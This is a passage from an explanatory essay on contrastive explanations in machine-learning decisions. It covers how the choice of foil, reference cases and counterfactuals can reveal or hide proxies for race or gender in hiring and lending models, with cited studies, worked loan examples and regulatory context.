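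The names also limit what can be concluded from the hiring result. They carry information about social class as well as race, and with only five names for each group, the gap could come from a few particular names. Morla and colleagues again found white men's names at the bottom when they pooled the results for a second set of profiles, but they used the same names.

### Choosing between two candidates

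An employer filling one position may ask a model to compare candidates directly. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) gave 29 models pairs of résumés for 177 occupations and asked them to choose a candidate by answering "1" or "2". Each model made 70,800 choices. The résumés stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status, so the study did not test proxies.

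The researchers compared models before and after alignment, which is further training on examples chosen to reflect human norms and preferences. Aligned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. Across ten matched pairs of models, alignment increased the advantages of female and Black candidates by about 400% and the disadvantage of disabled candidates by 152%.

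These increases look different when compared with the models' use of qualifications. Before alignment, the models chose almost at random, and alignment made them respond much more strongly to everything, including education and experience. Each demographic effect can be converted, using the reported coefficients, into an equivalent number of extra years of education.

| Candidate | Before alignment | After alignment |
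|---|---|---|
| Female | +1.2 years | +1.3 years |
| Black | +0.9 years | +1.0 years |
| Disabled | −1.6 years | −0.9 years |

Relative to the effect of education, the advantages hardly changed and the disadvantage of disabled candidates shrank, though the figures for the original models are rough because education had so little effect on their decisions. The demographic effects on selection did increase, which matters to candidates, but the increases do not show that alignment made demographics more important compared with merit.

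Wang and colleagues also combine a changed detail with a contrast between answers. They start with two candidates described as white, male and not disabled, and change one label for the first candidate. They record how this changes the model's internal representation just before it answers, and measure the part of the change that lies along the contrast direction u, which is the difference between the output vectors for "1" (the fact) and "2" (the foil). In the last layer of Olmo-3-32B, alignment shifted the label's effect towards hiring for women (+0.267) and Black candidates (+0.440), and away from hiring for disabled candidates (−0.083).

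Researchers could use the same measurement to test a possible proxy, such as a college or hobby, by changing that detail instead of a stated label. The result would show whether the detail affected the choice between the two candidates. Researchers would still need other evidence, such as Karvonen and Marks's race direction, to show that the model treated the detail as a sign of race.

### Side-by-side comparison can change the bias

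A comparison between candidates can affect a model's judgment as well as reveal it. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) studied 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African-American Vernacular English and the other in Standard American English. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The models saw each tweet separately in one test and both tweets together in another.

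The models generally rated the African-American versions worse even when the two versions were presented separately, and the difference usually grew when they appeared side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size (the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences) increased by 52%.

One possible reason is that the two tweets have the same meaning, so dialect is the most obvious difference between them. Real candidates differ in many other ways, which might make dialect less prominent. The models also rated tweets instead of choosing whom to hire, and additional versions of Llama did not consistently show the increase. The study therefore suggests that systems that compare candidates may discriminate, but it does not estimate by how much.

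In the hiring studies, names and stated identities mostly helped Black candidates, but here a dialect associated with Black Americans led to worse ratings. The tasks and models differ, so the results do not contradict each other. They suggest that an auditor who tested only names could conclude that a model favours a group and miss a proxy that works against that group.

Kondapally and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by training a Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. The training reduced the difference in ratings for about half of the traits when the model rated the tweets separately. When the model rated the two versions side by side, the difference shrank for four traits and grew for the other eight.

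## How is the contrast chosen?

Every contrastive explanation depends on a foil, a reference case or both. Often a software developer sets the rule for choosing them long before anyone asks a question. Two sensible rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same proxy.

### Six rules for choosing a foil

The table applies six rules to the loan applicant, whose scores were 3.5 for Decline, 2.3 for Review and 2.0 for Approve. The last column gives area's contribution to the margin.

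| Foil | What the rule needs | Question it answers | Area's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one the user names | A user who knows the alternatives | Why not the outcome I had in mind? | 1.0 if she names Approve, 0 if she names Review |
| The runner-up | The model's scores | Why did this class beat its closest rival? | 0 |
| The correct decision | The right answer | Why did the model make this mistake? | Unknown |
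| The class for which a given feature matters most | A suspected feature | Which choice does this feature affect most? | 1.0 |
| The decision a person was likely to make | Records of people's decisions | Why not what most people would have decided? | 1.0 or 0 |
| Every valid foil | A list of possible decisions | Why none of the alternatives? | 1.0 for one foil, so area is included |

Only the first rule is sure to answer the question the user has in mind. If an applicant asks why she was not approved, the answer will include area. But she has to know which decisions were possible, and an auditor checking thousands of refusals cannot ask each applicant for a foil.

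The runner-up is a convenient default because the software can identify it from the scores, but it varies between applicants. If this applicant's income were 1.2 instead of 1, Approve would score 2.4 and overtake Review as the runner-up, and area would reappear in the explanation with a contribution of 1.0. Among people with the same debt in the same district, those with the lowest incomes would therefore never see the proxy in their explanations.

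The correct decision works well as a foil for debugging, which is why Tan and colleagues used it to explain language models' mistakes. It is much harder to use for loans, because a lender seldom learns whether a declined applicant would have repaid. The lender could treat its staff's past decisions as correct, but if the staff also turned down people from area 1, the model's refusal would not count as a mistake and there would be nothing to explain.

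An auditor who suspects a feature can pick the foil for which that feature matters most, as in the ranking of occupations by the effect of gender. If the suspected feature is area, the foil is Approve. This rule is good at exposing a suspected proxy but cannot find new ones.

### Foil trees

Van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, turn a foil into a short list of rules. Their method works for any classifier because it trains a decision tree to imitate the classifier's decisions. It has eight steps:

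1. Take the model's decision as the fact, here Decline.
2. Take the foil from the user's question, or use the second most likely class. Suppose the applicant asks about Approve.
3. Collect a sample of real or generated cases and record the model's decision for each.
4. Train a tree to separate the foil from all other classes, giving more weight to cases that resemble the applicant's.
5. Find the fact-leaf, which is the end of the branch that the applicant's own data lead to.
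6. Find a foil-leaf, which is the end of a branch labelled Approve. The researchers choose the one with the fewest tests between it and the fact-leaf.
7. Discard the tests that come out the same way on both branches, and merge any remaining tests of the same feature.
8. Put the remaining conditions for the foil into words.

Step 7 can remove a proxy. Suppose everyone in the sample has an income of 1, so the model approves people with debts below 1 in area 1 and below 2 in area 0. Two trees describe this rule equally well.

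| First test in the tree | Applicant's branch | Nearest branch for Approve | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Area 1, debt of 1 or more | Area 1, debt below 1 | Debt should be below 1 |
| Debt | Debt of 2 or more | Debt below 2, area 0 | Debt should be below 2 and area should be 0 |

If the tree tests area first, both branches lie within area 1, and the method discards area because they share it. A tree is likely to test area first when area is the best single predictor of approval, as it would be if most people in the sample had debts between 1 and 2. The method could therefore leave out a proxy because the model's decisions depend heavily on it.

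Other ways of choosing the foil-leaf would sometimes avoid this. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that the nearest leaf may cover only a few cases or classify them badly. They suggest favouring more accurate leaves, which would make the explanations longer but more widely applicable.

Swapping the fact and the foil also changes the answer. "Why decline rather than approve?" requires a tree that separates Approve from the other two classes, while "why approve rather than decline?" requires one that separates Decline from the other two. These trees can use different features, as the model's decisions for people with an income of 0.5 illustrate:

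| | Area 0 | Area 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt below 1 | Approve | Review |
| Debt above 1 | Decline | Decline |

Someone in area 1 with a debt of 2.5 asks why the model declined the application rather than approving it. Approval requires a low debt and an address in area 0, so the answer mentions both. Someone in area 0 with a debt of 0.5 asks why the model approved the application rather than declining it. A debt above 1 is enough for a decline, so the answer mentions only debt, and an auditor who started from the approvals would miss the role of area.

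Even if both questions led to the same tree, the rules would be reversed, because the explanation gives the conditions that would make the case an example of the foil. The paper's sample dialogue seems to give the rule for the fact instead. In it, an iris classified as Setosa would need petals no more than 0.8 cm wide to be a Versicolor, but in the standard iris data Setosa has the narrow petals.

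The researchers tested the method with four types of model on each of three small datasets. The explanations contained 1.33 conditions on average, although the datasets had between 4 and 13 features. The trees agreed with the models fairly closely, with an average F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. For three of the four diabetes models, the method sometimes found no difference between the fact and the foil and returned an empty explanation. An auditor should not read an empty or short explanation as evidence that the model itself ignores a feature, since the explanation describes only the tree that imitates the model.

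### Predicting what a person would have chosen

The runner-up is the model's second choice, which may not be what the user expected. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) therefore built a second model to predict people's choices and used its prediction as the foil. They didn't ask users to decide first because earlier research had found that people dislike getting advice after they have made up their minds.

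In their experiment, participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One of them, Natalie, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor group activities. The AI recommended pilates. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including its low intensity and indoor setting. In the contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, and the only reason given for pilates was that it does more for flexibility.

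To find that difference, the software calculated how much each consideration contributed to each exercise's score, then subtracted one exercise's contributions from the other's, as in margin attribution. The predicted choices came from a model trained on unaided answers from other members of the public. It made one prediction per task, the same for every participant.

The analysis covered 628 people in five groups. Everyone completed five tasks alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then another five alone. Their results on the last five, adjusted for their results on the first five, measured how much they had learned.

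| Help received | Correct answers alone afterwards | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice, made first | 43% | 59% |

People learned significantly more from a contrast with the predicted choice than from an ordinary explanation (p = 0.02). The evidence that the choice of foil mattered is weaker. The predicted foil beat the random one by six percentage points, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues think the gap might be wider in medicine than in exercise, because a random exercise still does some good but a random treatment would usually be absurd.

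Contrasting with a participant's own choice did not produce significantly more learning than an ordinary explanation, even though that choice should be the perfect foil. Participants who saw this contrast also felt less competent and less free to make their own decisions than those who saw a contrast with a predicted choice. How competent participants felt did not correlate with how much they learned.

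None of the contrasts made people better at noticing the AI's errors. The simulated AI gave the best answer in 71% of tasks. When it was wrong, participants with AI help chose correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% of the time for those without it. One likely reason is that the foil in these tasks was even worse than the AI's suggestion, so the comparison made a bad recommendation look good. This matters for auditing because a lender could make a questionable decision look reasonable by comparing it with a worse one.

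A lender could train a similar model on its loan officers' past decisions. The explanation would mention area if the officers usually approved people like the applicant, because the foil would then be Approve, but not if they usually sent such people to review. Choosing the foil this way helps users understand where their judgment differs from the model's, but whether they see the proxy depends on the officers' past decisions.

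### When nobody names a foil

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, considers all possible foils to avoid guessing. A BDI (belief, desire, intention) agent is a program that chooses actions according to its goals, beliefs and preferences. The programmer arranges the goals in a tree, with branches for alternative ways of achieving them.

In the main example, an agent wants coffee and can get it from the kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, which may be the agent's own or a colleague's. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

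- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann, whose office has the coffee machine, was out.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the user asks why it didn't take a colleague's card instead, only two parts of the explanation remain, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. The rest would have been the same with either card. If the user doesn't name a foil, the software works out the answer for every valid foil and combines them, leaving out a reason only if it is irrelevant to all of the foils.

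A valid foil is something the agent did not do but could have done instead. To check this without simulating every possible sequence of events, Winikoff looks for a point in the tree where the agent chose between alternatives. The actual action must be a possible first step of the alternative the agent took, and the foil must be a possible first step of one the agent rejected. Going to the shop is therefore a valid foil for getting the card, but paying at the shop is not, because the agent would have had to go there first.

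The combined answer can be as long as the full explanation. Under these rules, the comparison with going to the shop keeps all six parts, so a user who names no foil gets the complete list. Naming a foil can shorten the explanation. In 1,000 randomly generated trees, the median length of contrastive explanations with a specific foil stayed roughly the same once the full explanation had more than ten parts.

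For the loan applicant, the valid foils are Review and Approve, and the combined answer includes area because it matters for one of them. The union is therefore the safest of the six rules for finding a proxy. It takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of classes, and the combined list must record which foil each feature relates to, or the reader cannot tell whether area matters for Review or Approve.

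A study of 104 people suggests why guessing the foil is risky. Participants who saw contrastive explanations of a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone trusted both systems more than those who saw full explanations. But when participants compared the two kinds directly, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two. In one scenario, the robot explained why it flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suspects that participants had not been wondering about tossing it.

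### Choosing the reference cases

The same problem arises with the cases an applicant is compared with. When each feature simply adds to or subtracts from the output, as in the loan model's margin, a feature's Shapley value is its contribution for the applicant minus its average contribution across the reference cases. The applicant's area is 1, so area's Shapley value is 1 minus the average area, which is the share of reference cases from the other district.

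The next table explains her margin for Decline over Approve. As in the earlier example, all other applicants have an income of 1, and debts range evenly from 0 to 4 in both districts and both groups.

| Reference cases | Debt contributes | Area contributes |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All approved applicants | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Applicants who were only just approved | 1.00 | 0.50 |
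| Applicants from her own district | 0.50 | 0 |
| The 100 most similar approved applicants | About 1.5 | 0 |
| Members of the protected group | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| People outside the protected group | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Merrick and Taly would recommend comparing her only with approved applicants. This gives area more weight than comparing her with everyone does, because two thirds of the approved applicants live in the other district.

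Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, prefer to compare a person with a cluster of similar people, such as the older men in their mortality example. They used an algorithm to find eight clusters by age and sex, and they recommend clustering by meaningful features that people cannot change, so that the explanation emphasizes things like exercise. An auditor looking for discrimination would usually want the opposite. In the loan example, even clustering by group membership, which is not a model input, reduces area's contribution from 0.50 to 0.20.

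In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) also choose similar cases, but only ones with a different outcome. They argue that a rejected customer wants to know why similar people were accepted, which an average over all accepted people does not explain. For example, a newcomer with no mortgage learns little from a comparison with established homeowners. Their method uses the 100 nearest cases that received the other decision as the reference cases. It also indicates whether each feature should go up or down, which an ordinary Shapley value does not.

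They tested the advice on simulated people rather than real applicants. Each simulated person started out rejected and changed up to a few of the highest-ranked features until the model accepted them. They measured the size of a change by how far it moved the person relative to everyone else in the data. On two credit datasets and one about wine, using nearby cases as the contrast led to smaller changes more often than using the entire training set, the cases the model had accepted, or the cases whose recorded outcome was favourable. The test slightly favours the new method, because its simulated users followed directions calculated from each person's neighbours, while users of the other methods had to rely on general trends in the data.

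Advice that is easy to follow may well omit a proxy. Albini and colleagues measure distance by how far a person would move in the ranking for each feature. For the loan applicant, reducing her debt from 2.5 to 1 means passing 37.5% of the population. Changing district alone counts as 50%, and she would still have to reduce her debt to 2, for a total of 62.5%. Approved applicants in her own district are at most 62.5% away, even those with no debt. As long as her district has at least 100 approved applicants, all her reference cases come from there and area gets zero.

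The last row of the table is the most useful for an auditor who has data on group membership. Comparing her with people outside the protected group raises area's contribution to 0.80, because most of them live in the other district. The contribution is the part of the difference between her score and theirs that comes from where they live. Area doesn't affect her score more than before, since its coefficient is still 1.

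### Letting the purpose decide

Watson (2022) argues in *Rational Shapley Values* that no single comparison is best and that the choice should depend on who is asking and why. A person might want to check a model for bias, guard against errors, learn about the world or find out how to get a better result. Each purpose leads to a decision, such as whether to sue. Watson therefore proposes choosing the reference cases that give the person the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of acting on the explanation, weighted by how likely the person thinks each outcome is.

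The enquirer chooses which outcome to compare with and which features the reference cases should share with the original case. Watson illustrates this with an applicant called Ruth from the German credit data. The model gave her a 73% chance of success, just short of the 74% she needed. Because the average was 70%, an ordinary Shapley explanation would show why she did better than average. Comparing her with successful applicants who shared her demographic characteristics showed that the length of the loan, which she could change, had counted against her.

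Gender and marital status received exactly zero in Ruth's explanation because the reference cases had the same gender and marital status as she did. Watson treats this as a way to leave out features the user doesn't want to hear about, but it would hide the model's use of them from an auditor.

Watson used a different comparison to audit COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. Its code is secret, so he trained a model to imitate its scores for violent crime, using age, sex, race, number of previous offences and whether the current charge was a felony. He explained the scores of the 264 defendants with the highest predicted risk, 94% of whom were African American. The reference cases were 356 people aged 33 or under who had at least one previous offence but were in the lower half of predicted risk.

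With these reference cases, the contribution of race differed significantly more between Black and white defendants than it did with the whole dataset (p < 0.001). In a purely additive model, changing the reference cases would shift both groups' contributions by the same amount and leave the gap unchanged. The larger gap therefore suggests that race interacts with other features, such as age. However, only about 16 of the 264 defendants were not African American, so one side of the comparison has very few people. Race was also an input to the model, so this did not test for proxies.

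Watson considers the objection that people could keep changing the comparison until they got the answer they wanted. He replies that sometimes no cases will fit the description, that results based on a handful of cases should fail a proper statistical test, and that everyone should state which comparison they used. Only the last of these does much to stop a lender from hiding a proxy, because a comparison with thousands of people from the applicant's own district would easily have enough cases to avoid the first two problems.

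The choice of contrast also depends on whose purpose it serves. Applicants and auditors want different comparisons, and a lender that chooses the contrast may mainly want to avoid a lawsuit. Each of them can use expected utility to decide which explanation to prefer, but that method does not determine whose preference should count.

### What lenders have to tell applicants

US law settles part of this question for lenders. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9* interprets the section of Regulation B on notifying rejected applicants. It accepts the two comparison groups that Sudjianto and Burakov describe for choosing the main reasons for a rejection: applicants who passed exactly or narrowly, and all applicants. A lender can list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of either group.

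These groups work quite well in the loan example. Both include people from the two districts, and area contributes 0.50 with either. It ties with debt when the applicant is compared with all applicants, and comes second when she is compared with those who only just passed. A lender that followed either method would therefore have reason to list the applicant's district. The applicant would still need to know who lives there to recognise it as a possible proxy for group membership.

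The European Union's leading case is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The company behind the assessment told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought she should receive much more, including the data used about her (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula and the value assigned to each factor.

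The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must explain the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how. Merely handing over an algorithm is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a variation in their data "would have led to a different result". That would be a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not require one in every case.

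The suggestion leaves open which data to vary and by how much. A lender could follow it by telling the loan applicant what income she would have needed, without mentioning area. Telling her the debt limits in both districts would also follow it, but only that answer would reveal the proxy.

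## What goes wrong when the contrast is arbitrary or unclear?

A contrastive explanation can be correct and still mislead. Sometimes readers do not know which comparison it makes and assume a different one. In other cases the comparison is clear but arbitrary, and an equally reasonable one would have produced a different explanation.

### Which foil do people assume?

People rarely state the foil when they ask why something happened, so their listeners have to guess it. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied these guesses with 200 people in the United States, using 15 short stories made up of three versions each of five scenarios. In one story, Frank wants cooler air, and Sally opens the window, although the air conditioning would work better. "Why did Sally open the window?" could mean why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, or why she,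 rather than Frank, opened it.

About 50 people read the stories and chose which of three options the questioner meant. Three other groups of about the same size read the same stories and answered different questions. The table shows how closely their answers matched the foils the first group chose.

| Question | Correlation with the chosen foil |
|---|---|
| What could happen next? | 0.58 |
| Which alternative is closest to what happened? | 0.62 |
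| What could have happened instead? | 0.82 |

The last question differs from the first because people answer it after they know the outcome. Before Sally acts, Frank seems likely to do something about the heat. Once she has opened the window, the obvious alternative is that she could have turned on the air conditioning. The answers to the three questions overlapped a lot, which makes their effects hard to separate, but the last question was also the best predictor when the researchers analysed all three together.

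Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the task to four language models, asking each one 50 times per story. Llama-3.1-70B's most common choice matched people's in 12 of the 15 stories, and GPT-5.2's did in 10. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, matched in 6 and 5, and guessing would match in about 5. All four are older models, and newer ones may do better. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people state the foil when they ask a chatbot a why-question.

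The study covered everyday actions, and participants picked foils from a list instead of thinking of their own, so it cannot show directly what a declined loan applicant has in mind. But if she also thinks of what could have happened instead, her foil is probably approval. Software that uses the runner-up as the foil chooses the class with the closest score, which seems more like the second question in the table than the third.

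### Misreading a correct explanation

Suppose the loan applicant asks why the model declined her application, and the software uses Review as the foil without telling her. It reports that her debt counted against her and that her income and area contributed nothing. This correctly answers "why decline rather than review?"

If she takes it as an answer to "why decline rather than approve?", she will wrongly conclude that a higher income would not have helped and that her district did not matter. The model would have approved her with an income above 1.75, and her district added 1.0 to Decline's lead over Approve.

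The opposite mistake can produce a false accusation. An auditor might see that area contributed 1.0 and assume the foil was Review. She would then conclude that living in area 1 makes the model decline people instead of sending them to a member of staff, although area has no effect on that choice.

Reference cases cause similar confusion because readers usually cannot see them. Albini and colleagues point out that people need access to the reference data to interpret Shapley values properly. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represent but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for use.

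### Three of four explanations miss the proxy

Stating the contrast prevents these misreadings, but the contrast may still be poorly chosen. Pairing each of the loan applicant's two foils with each of the two approved reference applicants used earlier, one from each district, gives four valid explanations. Area contributes 1.0 when the foil is Approve and the reference applicant lives in area 0, but nothing in the other three explanations.

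The choices that hide the proxy are easy to defend, because review is the runner-up and the approved applicant in area 1 has more in common with the person asking. A developer who always used the runner-up as the contrast would get zero for the proxy with either reference applicant, so adding more reference cases would not help.

Changing the contrast can also reverse a feature's apparent effect. In an invented example from Albini and colleagues, one feature counted in a rejected person's favour when that person was compared with the whole training set, but became the main reason for the rejection when the comparison was with similar people whom the model had accepted.

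### Equally close counterfactuals

Counterfactual explanations have the same problem when several changes are equally small. Take an applicant with debt 1.5, income 1 and area 1, whom the loan model declines. Any one of these changes would get the application approved:

- reducing debt below 1;
- raising income above 1.25;
- moving to area 0.

When several counterfactuals each change one feature, a program that looks for the fewest changes ranks them equally. If it stops at the first one it finds, the search order determines whether the explanation includes a feature such as area.

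A distance measure can be used to choose between tied answers, but different measures lead to different choices. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 25-year-old who earns €25,000. A hypothetical model would change its decision if this person were 35 and earned €65,000, or if they were 70 and still earned €25,000. The second option changes fewer features, but the first is closer once age and income are on comparable scales.

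Methods for generating counterfactual explanations often disagree in practice. *Disagreement Amongst Counterfactual Explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2023) compared 12 methods on 40 datasets and found a high level of disagreement across more than 192,000 explanations. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), even very similar methods can recommend changes to different features.

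*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) notes that the number of possible counterfactuals may grow exponentially with the number of features, but does not see this as necessarily a problem, because software can rank them by relevance to the user. That is reasonable for someone who wants advice, but for an auditor, the ranking could put the counterfactuals that reveal a proxy near the bottom. An organisation can also select explanations that make its model look fair. This is one reason to worry about the "unchecked power" over explanations that Barocas (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, attributes to decision makers.

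### Different samples, different reasons

SHAP users often draw reference cases at random, so running the software again can change the explanation. Suppose a lender explains the original applicant's margin for Decline over Approve by comparing her with 100 randomly chosen applicants. As before, the other applicants all have an income of 1 and debts spread evenly from 0 to 4 in both districts.

On average, debt and area each contribute 0.50. In 95% of samples, debt's contribution will be between about 0.27 and 0.73, and area's between about 0.40 and 0.60. Area therefore contributes more than debt in roughly half of the samples. If the lender reported only the main reason, whether it told the applicant about her area would depend on chance.

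An exact tie is unusual, but real explanations can be just as unstable. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained each prediction five times with the same model, using 100 random reference cases per run, and compared every pair of runs. The results below are for one type of neural network.

| Dataset | Predictions explained | Pairs of runs with different top features |
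|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% |

The model can be confident even when its explanation is unstable. It gave one applicant in the German dataset a 94% chance of being a bad credit risk, but two runs of the explanation method produced entirely different lists of the three most important features. The applicant's number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh across runs. This was an extreme case, and most explanations for that dataset were much more consistent.

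Using more reference cases usually helps. On Give Me Some Credit, the set of three most important features differed in 49% of pairs with 100 reference cases, but in only 19% with 1,600. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) recommends using as many as possible, although the computing time grows in proportion.

Some of the variation arises because the software tests only a fraction of the possible feature combinations. The German data have 16 features, which can be present or absent in 65,536 combinations, and the software tried at most 1,024. Some disagreement therefore remained even when Hwang and colleagues used all the training data as reference cases.

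Stability can also be misleading. Hwang and colleagues replaced the random sample with a summary of 100 typical cases, which made repeated runs much more consistent. But for a decision tree trained on Give Me Some Credit, the summary gave a different top three from the full data in 89% of comparisons, while random samples did so in only 6%. In the loan example, the explanation would be perfectly stable with Review as the foil, because area's contribution would be zero in every sample.

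### False alarms among 702 pairs

An auditor who tries many contrasts to avoid missing a proxy is likely to find some that falsely suggest one. For example, the 27 occupations in the biography study give 27 × 26 = 702 possible pairs of fact and foil.

Suppose gender has no effect on any of these choices, and the auditor tests each pair at the usual 5% significance level. She should expect

0.05 × 702 ≈ 35

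false alarms. If she tests 20 features instead of one, she will run 14,040 tests and expect 702 false alarms. She will probably also be most interested in the largest effects, which are the ones that chance is most likely to have exaggerated.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 demonstration of this mistake, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found areas of the brain that seemed to respond, because they tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the error with a language model that has random weights and so has learned nothing. Some patterns in the model's internal activity still correlated with whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative.

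The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 702 pairs, each test would need a p-value below

0.05 / 702 ≈ 0.00007.

This keeps the probability of any false alarm to at most 5%, but such a strict threshold can miss real effects. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the average share of false alarms among the results that pass (*The Tangled Web They Weave*, 2026).

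To use it, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no more than k × 0.05 / 702, and flags every pair up to that rank. For example, if the 50th smallest p-value is 0.003, she can flag at least 50 pairs, because 50 × 0.05 / 702 ≈ 0.0036. The method suits a first search, when a few false leads are acceptable. The standard version can be unreliable when tests are related, as they are when two pairs share an occupation. The stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli version allows for related tests.

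Correction does not solve every problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that some effects are too large to be due to chance but no larger than those in a random network. It recommends running the same analysis on a randomised version of the model. An auditor looking for gender effects could also shuffle the gender labels, repeat the whole search many times and record the largest effect each time. A real effect should be larger than nearly all of these recorded effects.

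The four explanations of the loan decision are exact calculations, so they don't require such a correction. Area contributes 1.0 in one of them, which proves that the model uses area, even though it contributes zero in the other three.

### Choosing the contrast in advance

Organisations can avoid arbitrary choices by deciding how to produce explanations before they see any results. Hinns and colleagues recommend that organisations declare the full procedure behind their explanations, including the random seeds, and that regulators set standards for each industry. An auditor could then repeat the procedure and check that it gives the same explanation.

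They acknowledge that a successful check shows only that the declared procedure could have produced the explanation. It does not show that nobody tried other procedures first. A contrast declared in advance can also be a poor one. A lender that committed in advance to the runner-up as its contrast would hide area from this applicant without intending to deceive.

### Reporting a range

A lender could instead report the lowest and highest contributions across a stated set of contrasts. The four contrasts in the loan example give these results:

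| Feature | Lowest | Highest | Contrast with the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1.6 | 2.0 | Approve, with either reference applicant |
| Income | 0 | 0 | – |
| Area | 0 | 1.0 | Approve, with the reference applicant in area 0 |

The range shows that debt matters in every comparison and that area matters a lot in at least one. An average would be less informative because it would give debt 1.8 and area only 0.25, making area look like a minor factor. Kumar and colleagues similarly question the averaging in Shapley values, because people find some contrasts more meaningful than others.

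Hwang and colleagues report ranges across repeated runs of SHAP and how often each feature is among the top three. These results show how much an explanation depends on the sample, but only for samples from the same population. If every reference applicant lived in area 1, the range for area would be 0 to 0.

The reference cases should therefore include people inside and outside the protected group. Among approved applicants in the loan example, only a third of group members live in area 0, compared with 89% of everyone else. With Approve as the foil, the applicant's explanation depends on which of them she is compared with:

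| Reference cases | Debt contributes | Area contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Approved group members | 1.83 | 0.33 |
| Approved applicants outside the group | 1.56 | 0.89 |

The large difference in area's contribution is a good reason to investigate area. But debt's contribution also changes, even though debt is unrelated to group membership among applicants as a whole. It changes because the model accepts higher debts in area 0, where most of the approved people outside the group live. A difference between the two rows is therefore not enough to identify a proxy.

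An auditor without data on group membership could at least make sure the reference cases include both districts and cover a wide range of values for every other feature.

### Does this make explanations too long?

Contrastive explanations appealed to researchers partly because they are short, but reporting every contrast loses much of that advantage. For example, explaining one biography with 26 foils and 100 reference cases would involve 2,600 comparisons.

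This objection is serious when the reader is an applicant. *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* warns that showing people several counterfactuals at once may confuse them, and looks at ways to display the counterfactuals side by side. Albini and colleagues say that researchers have not agreed on how to keep the amount of information manageable.

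*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* argues that a varied set of counterfactuals is often more informative than the single closest one. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) adds that offering several can help when developers do not know what a user needs.

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* describes a compromise between methods: generate counterfactuals with several of them and keep a small selection. A counterfactual is left out if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This works well for advice but can remove a counterfactual that changes a proxy. For the applicant with debt 1.5, changing income, debt or area alone would reverse the decision. The change in income is the smallest if one unit of income, one unit of debt and a change of area count equally. If the criteria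 were the number of changes and their size, only the income counterfactual would remain.

The objection is much weaker for auditors, who can use software to search thousands of comparisons and read only the unusual ones. A lender could give auditors the full range of comparisons and each applicant one short explanation that states its foil and reference cases. For the original applicant, it might say, "We declined your application rather than approving it mainly because of how your debt and district compared with those of all approved applicants." Auditors could check the short explanations against the full range to make sure they did not leave out an important feature.

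## Do people notice a proxy when an explanation shows it?

A well-chosen contrast can put a proxy into an explanation, but the reader still has to recognise it. Someone who learns that an applicant's college counted against her may think this reflects the college's quality, without realising that nearly all its students are women. Experiments suggest that people often miss such a link unless someone points it out.

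### Gender compared with women's colleges

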